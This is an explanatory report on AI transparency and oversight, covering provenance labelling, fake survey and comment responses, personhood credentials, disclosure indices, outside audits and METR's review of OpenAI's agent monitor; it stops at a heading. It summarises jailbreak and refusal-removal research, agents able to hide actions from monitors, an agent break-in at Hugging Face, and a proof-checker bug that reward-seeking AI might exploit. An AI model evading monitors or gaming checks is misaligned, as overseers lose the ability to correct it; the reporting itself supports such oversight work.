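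A provenance record is usually stored in the file's metadata, not in the picture itself. Converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the record, so its absence is weak evidence of where a picture came from. Watermarks can partly make up for this. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to mark its images with Google's SynthID, which Google designed to survive screenshots and compression.

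Social media platforms often discard the records too. In a Washington Post test that the AI Incident Database describes, all eight platforms stripped the record from an AI-made video. Only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description, where few viewers would look.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In March 2026 it tried again with more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

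| Platform | Share of AI items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended on which tool made the item and which device uploaded it. Meta, which owns Instagram and helps run C2PA, did not seem to be adding C2PA records to content from its own AI website. But *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. The technology evidently works when both the AI company and the platform use it, so most of these failures seem to come from a lack of effort or coordination.

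The audits should be the easy case, because they used files from well-known generators and nobody was trying to hide where the files came from. Someone who wanted to deceive people would choose a generator that adds no marks.

### Surveys and public comments

Officials learn what people object to partly through opinion surveys and public consultations, and AI can contaminate both with fake responses. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, income and set of opinions. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner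 in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

Those polls were very close, so a little contamination could change the result. It takes more when opinion is less evenly divided. If 45% of 1,000 respondents wanted the government to suspend an AI system, adding 100 fake respondents who agreed would raise that to 50%, and would cost five dollars at Westwood's price.

Surveys are vulnerable to contamination by AI, but that doesn't establish how many are contaminated now. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, whether they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. About 34% said they had. These were real people with real opinions, but AI-written answers tend to resemble one another, so surveys may miss the unusual answers that point to new problems, which are often the most useful.

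Public consultations had this problem before modern AI existed. The New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. One 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them. Much of that text was repetitive, which helps investigators, but a language model can word every comment differently. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed this in 2019 by sending 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, a primitive model by current standards, to a federal consultation on healthcare in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who later tried to pick them out did no better than chance.

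Fake comments do less harm when officials weigh arguments instead of counting comments, because a good argument about a flaw in a safety test is useful whoever or whatever wrote it. Invented personal experience is more dangerous, as when a hundred comments describe injuries that never happened. Even if nobody counts the comments, somebody has to read them all, so a large number of plausible fakes can keep officials from noticing the few comments that matter.

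### Proving that one is a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy in which an issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The issuer then gives the person a digital credential to keep on a phone or other device. When a website requires proof, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

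The website also needs to stop one person from opening a thousand accounts. The device can compute a pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the website's name:

pseudonym = F(secret, website)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, so someone who tries to comment twice on a consultation appears under the same pseudonym both times. Nobody can work out the secret from the result. The person has an unrelated pseudonym on another website, so the two sites can't combine their records to track people. In a well-designed system, even the issuer can't tell where anyone uses a credential. This matters for people who object to powerful organisations. An employee could prove to a regulator's website that a real person is complaining without giving a name.

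A credential doesn't stop its owner from pasting in text from a chatbot, or from renting the credential to someone else. But it does limit scale, because someone who wanted to submit 10,000 comments would need the credentials of 10,000 people, which costs far more than running a model 10,000 times.

The main political risk of personhood credentials comes from the issuer. If websites come to require credentials, an issuer can shut people out of public discussion by refusing or revoking them, and a dishonest issuer could create imaginary people to support its own side. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that people can go elsewhere. But if five issuers don't compare their records, one person could collect five credentials, and if they do compare them, they come closer to being a single issuer with a single database. Allowing five credentials per person to avoid that may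 be tolerable for a public comment system, but an election would need a stricter limit.

Proof-of-personhood checks could also keep people without documents or a suitable phone from being heard. Biometric checks work for some of these people but raise privacy problems. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each is a unique person, to stop collecting data in the country.

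*Personhood Credentials* makes a proposal but reports no trial of it. The cryptography is the best-understood part of the proposal. A useful trial would run the same consultation with and without credentials, then compare how many fake comments got in and how many genuine participants gave up.

### Community fact-checking

Credentials and watermarks leave aside whether a post is true. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp control it, so X looks for notes that please people who usually disagree. Its published algorithm predicts each rating as

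rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ × fₙ captures how well the note suits the rater's general viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. X's basic rule is to show a note when iₙ reaches about 0.4. If 90 like-minded people praise a note and 10 people with opposing views reject it, the note has 90% approval but probably a low iₙ. A note with 80% approval in both groups gets a higher iₙ.

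Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that adding a Community Note to a post on X reduced later reposts and likes by almost half. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was roughly an eighth, because most of the sharing took place before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.7 million proposed notes and found that more than 90% were never published.

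Despite the delay, users can write notes to correct a false caption on a genuine photograph, which AI labels can't do. But a true correction stays hidden if one camp rejects it. If AI safety became a strongly partisan issue, notes about it might rarely appear. The system also relies on its raters being people. Someone with enough fake accounts could have them imitate both camps and then agree, so community fact-checking is a promising place to try personhood credentials.

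### Labelling laws in the EU, California and China

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI text meant to inform people about matters of public interest, must also label them, with some exceptions. Companies may follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to Europe.

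A company that breaks the EU's marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The first national enforcement office in the EU opened in Poland on 28 October, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). It can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them. Common technical standards for marking and detection are unfinished, which will give companies grounds for dispute. The grace period has only just ended, so there is hardly any enforcement record by which to judge the rule.

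California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It requires hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, and a free tool for checking them, but it doesn't cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that only state authorities can seek penalties, so a citizen who finds unmarked content can complain but can't sue under the act. Duties for large platforms and device makers begin in 2027 and 2028.

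Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked that month whether 13 companies offered the required tool. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

The state changed the law within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new version, which took effect on 30 September. It covers generators of any size, not just those with more than a million monthly users, and no longer requires them to offer users a visible label. A provider that knows a business licensing its model has broken the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the business, which then has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system. The quick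 revision is a small example of a government correcting its own AI rules. But the new law also requires hidden marks to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Given the known weaknesses of watermarks, much will depend on how courts interpret "feasible".

China has the most visible enforcement of labelling rules. It requires both a label that people can see and hidden metadata that identify the service. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of cases published by the news agency Xinhua (新华网), describes how regulators ordered a Sichuan company to take a chatbot and image generator offline. The company had added neither kind of label and had skipped a compulsory safety assessment, so the missing labels may not have been enough on their own to prompt the order.

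A national campaign in China that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in its first phase, according to 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). The campaign targeted missing labels, unregistered models, poisoned training data and weak content filters, but the published totals don't show how many cases involved missing labels. It also removed more than six million pieces of information that regulators judged illegal or against the rules. An authority with that much power can enforce labelling quickly, but it can also remove citizens' accurate complaints, and hidden identifiers could make those complaints easier to trace to their source.

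## Observed openness in AI research and what outsiders have found

Outsiders have difficulty checking most of what AI companies say about their models because they can test only what a company lets them see. For example, a regulator needs a company's key to check its text watermark properly. Companies have reasons to keep some information private, but those reasons are better for some kinds than for others.

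### What a company can be open about

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects almost any increase in openness to help in the short term, because more people can use what researchers have already discovered. His long-term predictions depend on what a company shares.

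| What a developer shares | Expected benefit | Expected danger |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scientific ideas | A small group is less likely to monopolise AI | A closer race, with less room to pause |
| Safety techniques | More people can use and improve them | Little, unless they reveal other secrets |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Possibly a more intense race |
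| Goals and governance | More trust between rivals | Little |

Bostrom expects rivals with the same algorithms to differ mainly in their data and computing power. Sharing data as well should therefore narrow the gap between them, though he does not assess data sharing separately.

A closer race is dangerous because a developer with a small lead can take fewer safety precautions before it falls behind, as in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If a control method takes six months to build and test, a company with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but it cannot if its published code has helped a rival get within two months.

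Openness about capabilities helps rivals less than openness about methods, since knowing what a model can do is different from knowing how to build it. Rivals can still learn what is possible and worth funding. But people can't prepare for abilities they haven't heard of. Bostrom considers the overall effect mixed.

He also gives a reason why outsiders might be especially useful for safety. Developers soon find out if a model is less capable than they hoped, because it fails at its tasks, but they may believe for much longer that an unsafe model is safe, because nothing contradicts them.

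A company could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop later. Bostrom thinks this might bring many of the benefits of openness with little downside, but a company that can stop at any time hasn't made a credible promise to share anything. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code.

### What companies disclose now

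*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The table shows six companies whose scores fell.

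| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |

These figures exaggerate how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by vaguely describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

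The 2025 index also covers a different set of companies, with nine of the 14 from 2024 and four new ones that averaged 21.5. Without the new companies, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Companies also cooperated less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Mistral and Anthropic had prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to search for the information. This may explain some of Mistral's 37-point fall.

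Cases where a company stopped answering a question that had not changed are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, and no change in the scoring explains that. The scores describe companies' practices in 2025. The EU could not penalise companies for failing to publish a summary of their training data until August 2026, so disclosure about data may have improved since then.

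Outsiders' ability to check what a company publishes matters most for correcting mistakes, and the companies did poorly on this. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risks, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

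A company that releases a model's weights may still disclose little else. Among the companies with open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs had scores averaging about 80, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) discusses "open-washing", in which a company advertises a system as open while withholding the parts that outsiders would need in order to examine it.

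AI could make this kind of audit cheaper. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for the information. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant. An agent like this can find disclosures that are hard to locate on a company's website, but it still depends on the company to publish the information.

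### Faults that outsiders found

Outsiders can find some faults just by using a model. Smith and colleagues mention users who discovered that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Finding other faults requires retraining the model, looking inside it or searching its training data.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues studied what happens to a model's safeguards when customers fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service broke its safeguards and cost less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened them, though less. A company that customised a chatbot for its staff could therefore have made it less safe without knowing.

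In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues calculated which changes to a prompt would make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. This required the model's weights, so they used an open model. The method produced strings that looked like nonsense but got past the safeguards when added to a request. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as GPT-3.5, though rarely on Claude 2. The researchers had thus found a weakness in closed models by studying an open one, and they told the companies before publishing. Companies could quickly block the published strings, but anyone could use the method to generate more.

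Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) later studied how models refuse requests by comparing the internal activity of 13 open models as they read harmful and harmless requests. In each model, a single pattern of activity largely determined whether it refused. When the researchers erased the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests. This was useful evidence that the safety training was shallow, but it also gave people who wanted an open model without safeguards a cheap way to make one.

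Open data led to a different kind of correction. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images used to train image generators, included links to more than a thousand known images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders could not have searched a secret dataset this way. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not remove existing copies of the original or change the models already trained on it.

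These cases fit Bostrom's expectation that outsiders would help with safety, but they are successes that became well known. They don't show how many faults outsiders miss, or whether the companies already knew about the ones outsiders found.

Outside checking seems to be rare even in safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. A new paper also can't cite checks made after it appears, so a better study would look for later replications. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations, which helps readers see what to check.

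Access doesn't help much if people lack the means to use it. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that releases a model for a minority dialect, hoping speakers will adapt it to their needs. The licence allows this, but the speakers may lack the computers and skills to do it, or may not know they are allowed to. Similarly, a university that can download a frontier-sized model for safety research may not be able to afford to run it. In the Transparency Index, only five of the 13 companies disclosed how outside researchers could get free credits to use their models.

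### How much do open weights add to misuse?

Open weights are hard to control as well as impossible to recall. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove the safeguards cheaply and that licences do little to stop them. For example, Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Smith and colleagues reply that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available AI is, since people can also misuse popular closed models on a large scale. On this view, the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that open weights add to what would happen anyway. Suppose 10 people a year would commit a certain crime with the help of closed models and search engines, and 12 would if they also had an open-weight model. The model's marginal risk is then two crimes a year, although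 it may have played a part in all 12.

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model was still less capable in both areas than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. It did slightly better in biology than existing open models, but not by enough to change what was possible. This was a sensible test, and more direct than checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests. However, OpenAI was judging its own release, and the result applies only to that model.

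Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding on releases. If developers compare each new model with the open models already available, they may approve ten small increases in risk in a row without anyone deciding whether the total is acceptable. Comparing an open model with a closed one also leaves out what can be done after release, since only the closed model's developer can step in after discovering misuse.

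In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. That is somewhat reassuring, since people had downloaded such models in huge numbers. But Özcan and colleagues warned against treating it as evidence of safety, and we can infer little from it about the more capable models released since then.

The delay between closed and open models could provide a warning period. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. During that time, people can see how criminals misuse a closed model, then strengthen defences before anyone can download an equivalent. This works only if the closed model's developer looks for misuse and tells others what it finds. The warning period also gets shorter as open models catch up.

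Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which a developer makes a model more open only as it shows that doing so is safe. A developer might first let outside evaluators examine the weights on secure computers, then admit a wider group of researchers, and publish the weights only if neither group finds a serious danger. The developer can reverse every stage except publication, so outsiders could find many of the faults that open weights reveal while the developer could still withdraw the model.

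The strongest objection to a tiered system is that it gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a suitable researcher. If the developer decides, it can exclude its critics. A public body would be a better choice, but it might favour large institutions and leave out the independent programmers who benefit most from open weights. Özcan and colleagues also concede that one company can publish the kind of model that another has judged too dangerous, so under a voluntary system the least cautious company would determine what gets released.

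Developers might avoid some of this conflict by making the weights less dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from models' training data without noticeably harming the models' other abilities. Attempts to restore the knowledge with further training, on up to 300 million words and word fragments, did not fully succeed. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. If the method works for much larger models, developers could publish weights for outsiders to examine while leaving out some of the knowledge that makes people reluctant to release them.

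### Checking 722 mathematics papers

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 avoided most of these dangers, since a proof is rarely useful as a weapon. The manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

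OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and replace an outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Within three days, it had changed or withdrawn 17 papers, or 2.4% of the total. The share that needs correcting is probably higher, because few people could have read much of the release by then.

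Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers came from a model OpenAI had not released. Mathematicians could therefore check the proofs but not examine the system that produced them. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI was open about a capability and kept the science behind it secret.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a paper in Lean works roughly like this:

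1. Someone translates the theorem, and every definition it uses, into Lean.
2. Someone writes the proof in steps small enough for the computer to follow.
3. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

If the kernel accepts a proof, mathematicians no longer need to search hundreds of pages for a wrong sign. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. By itself, that is weak evidence for Lean, because 55% of the papers had no code, and a single error would probably have turned up among them even if checking made no difference. How the kernel works is a better reason for confidence.

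### What still needs a human reader

The kernel checks the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "even" so that no number qualifies. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A person has to read the definitions to notice the mistake.

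A simpler mismatch occurred often in OpenAI's release. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the Xena blog's count of 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

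The kernel can also have bugs. In 2026, developers found one in Lean that could make it accept a false proof, and an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit such a bug. Xena therefore recommends further tests for AI-written code, and noted in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. These tests take far less work than checking every proof by hand. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers in Lean, so authors can now catch many errors before anyone else sees them.

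A proof checker doesn't detect missing credit, because every step in a paper can be valid even if its main idea comes from earlier work that it never mentions. The outdated citation in OpenAI's release is a minor example of a mistake that only someone who knows the literature would notice.

A proof can also be correct without explaining anything. According to an assessment that theHigherGeometer quoted in October, most or all of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, but this will take time. AI can help with this too. One reader asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the papers and got it.

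Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. A group whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association said that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and called posting more than 700 documents at once a show of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared its statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw papers it couldn't repair. Both positions have some merit, since OpenAI corrected its known errors quickly but also gave other people a lot to read without asking them.

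Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a rushed effort could do lasting damage. This is a concern about lock-in, because if thousands of later proofs use a badly chosen definition, replacing it means repairing all of them.

Mathematics is unusually easy to check openly, because people can state a theorem exactly and a machine can verify its proof. Nobody can state and prove in this way that a chatbot will never help a terrorist. As Navaie points out, safety researchers have to show that something won't happen, even when people try to make it happen, and no finite set of tests covers every possible attempt. So outside checks of safety claims will depend more on access and judgement than checks of proofs do.

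### Rules for science done by machines

If AI systems can produce papers faster than people can read them, somebody else has to do more of the reading. In November 2026 Törnberg proposed that anyone operating a research agent should have to review other work in order to publish. Operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit papers, and papers that are harder to evaluate would require more credits. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had needed three reviews, and each review had earned one credit, OpenAI would have had to supply 2,166 reviews before posting them all.

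That would discourage anyone from flooding a field with papers, but it could also lead to thousands of careless reviews, or to operators approving one another's work. Törnberg therefore suggests reviewing the reviews. Another problem is that the company with the most computing power could earn the most credits, and its models would then review a large share of everyone else's research.

Törnberg would also separate the decision about whether a result is sound from the decision about whether it deserves attention, which journals usually make together. Journals had limited space, so they often rejected sound but unexciting work, such as failed replications. A journal for machines could publish everything that meets its standard of evidence and rank it afterwards. This suits mathematics particularly well, because a proof checker can do much of the checking for soundness, leaving people to decide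 which results are worth understanding.

Publication would be provisional, and the record would show whether a paper's claims still stood. Agents would earn rewards for replications and successful challenges as well as for new results. People would set the research priorities and decide which risks were acceptable, while the agents would work out how to do the research.

MoltJournal, a journal that AI agents use through a software interface, applies five of Törnberg's seven principles. Törnberg presents it as an illustration and doesn't assume that rules designed for people will work for agents. Operators can copy or replace agents, and concern for reputation may have little influence on how agents behave. He proposes giving identical groups of agents different rules and comparing the science they produce. For example, researchers could let one group read everything and restrict what another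 can see, plant the same errors in both, and measure how long each error lasts. Historians can't run a controlled comparison like this on past events, such as the First World War's disruption of the flow of German journals to Harvard.

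## Cases of objection by employees and outside evaluators

Outsiders can check much more when a company lets them inside. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI admitted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. The researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In this system, an AI model reviews the agents' actions and flags signs of misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) for a person to examine.

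### What METR found

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen employees. They worked under escort, on devices that stayed in OpenAI's offices.

The researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For the company's coding agents, 99.2% was eligible, but the monitor skipped about a tenth of that eligible activity between May and July. If both figures hold for the same months, the monitor covered about 89% of the coding agents' activity. When the visit began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success). The researchers also found that agents could, in principle, have hidden hundreds of their recent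 actions from the monitor. They could not establish whether any agent had exploited the gaps.

METR published the findings on 22 October, after OpenAI had removed details that might help someone repeat the worst exploit. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the patches. Outsiders found the flaws and made them public, but OpenAI alone decided which to patch and vouched for the patches.

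### Did the report cause the repairs?

The report's publication can't explain all of the changes, because some came before it. On 18 August, a week after the visit ended and two months before METR published the report, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two other developments: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's staff had also spotted one of the gaps before the researchers arrived and fixed it during the visit.

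The visit may have mattered more than the report. The researchers probably deserve credit for the repairs to the flaws they discovered, since OpenAI could hardly have fixed flaws it didn't know about. The wider monitoring seems to have had several causes, and OpenAI might have introduced it anyway.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reports that by October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, since reinforcement learning previously had no coverage. But it can't be compared directly with the estimate of 75% to 94%, because that estimate included models as weak as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A second visit using the same measurements would show how much the coverage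 of those agents has improved.

METR described the exercise as a pilot for giving outsiders deep access. The exercise shows that a company can allow such access and withstand the publicity, but the access still depends on an invitation. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in earlier that summer, OpenAI initially planned for METR to spend two days on its premises. The data proved too limited, and METR could continue only because OpenAI invited it back twice.

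### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the same day that an investigation had confirmed the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

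The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they sent it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The researchers worried that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

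OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, accusing the three of a breach of trust and saying its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the researchers' side in more detail. Korbak was told that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

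Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other employees. To judge between the accounts, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said at the time, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by people who weren't raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published none of this. The researchers' objection reached people with authority, but all of those people belonged to or advised the company whose conduct was in question.

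METR's critical report appeared two weeks after the letter, but the researchers had finished their visit in August, so the report does not show that outside evaluation was unharmed. A better test would be whether employees are as candid with the next evaluators as the dozen who gave interviews in the summer. Employees have reason to be cautious, because most of the named employees who exposed corporate fraud in the study by Dyck and colleagues said they had lost their jobs or their usual duties.

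### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators who find a fault also need permission to describe it publicly. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 13 October that cites two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for evaluators to be free to release their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI had taken a similar position within days.

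The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two AI companies at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also prevent an evaluator from noticing that two companies share the same weakness.

Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts. One of Reuters's sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so an objection may have worked before it became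 public. The sources don't establish whether Anthropic changed its position or, if it did, why.

Letting a company remove details from an evaluator's report is much less dangerous than letting it approve the conclusions. METR's readers could learn that agents might have escaped monitoring, and roughly on what scale, without learning how. If OpenAI had been able to block the whole report, readers would have learned none of this. A company could still use the right to remove details to hide a conclusion, for example by calling an embarrassing number a trade secret. One remedy would be to let a third party, such as a regulator, see the full report and rule on disputed cuts.

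Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody edits them. In September, Anthropic appointed Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first evaluator based inside the company. Anthropic pays Faculty, although it concedes that evaluation should not be funded this way.

### Doubts about unreleased models

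On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that some AI employees doubted that unreleased models could be released safely. Outsiders cannot easily test that judgement, because they don't have the models. The employees may know about serious faults, or they may be unusually pessimistic, and readers can't tell from a news report how widely colleagues share their view.

The timing of the objection is encouraging because the company can still correct the mistake without withdrawing anything. But a model can do harm even when it is held back from customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI.

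Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The doubtful employees might have wanted this kind of decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they influenced it.

### OpenAI stops its own training

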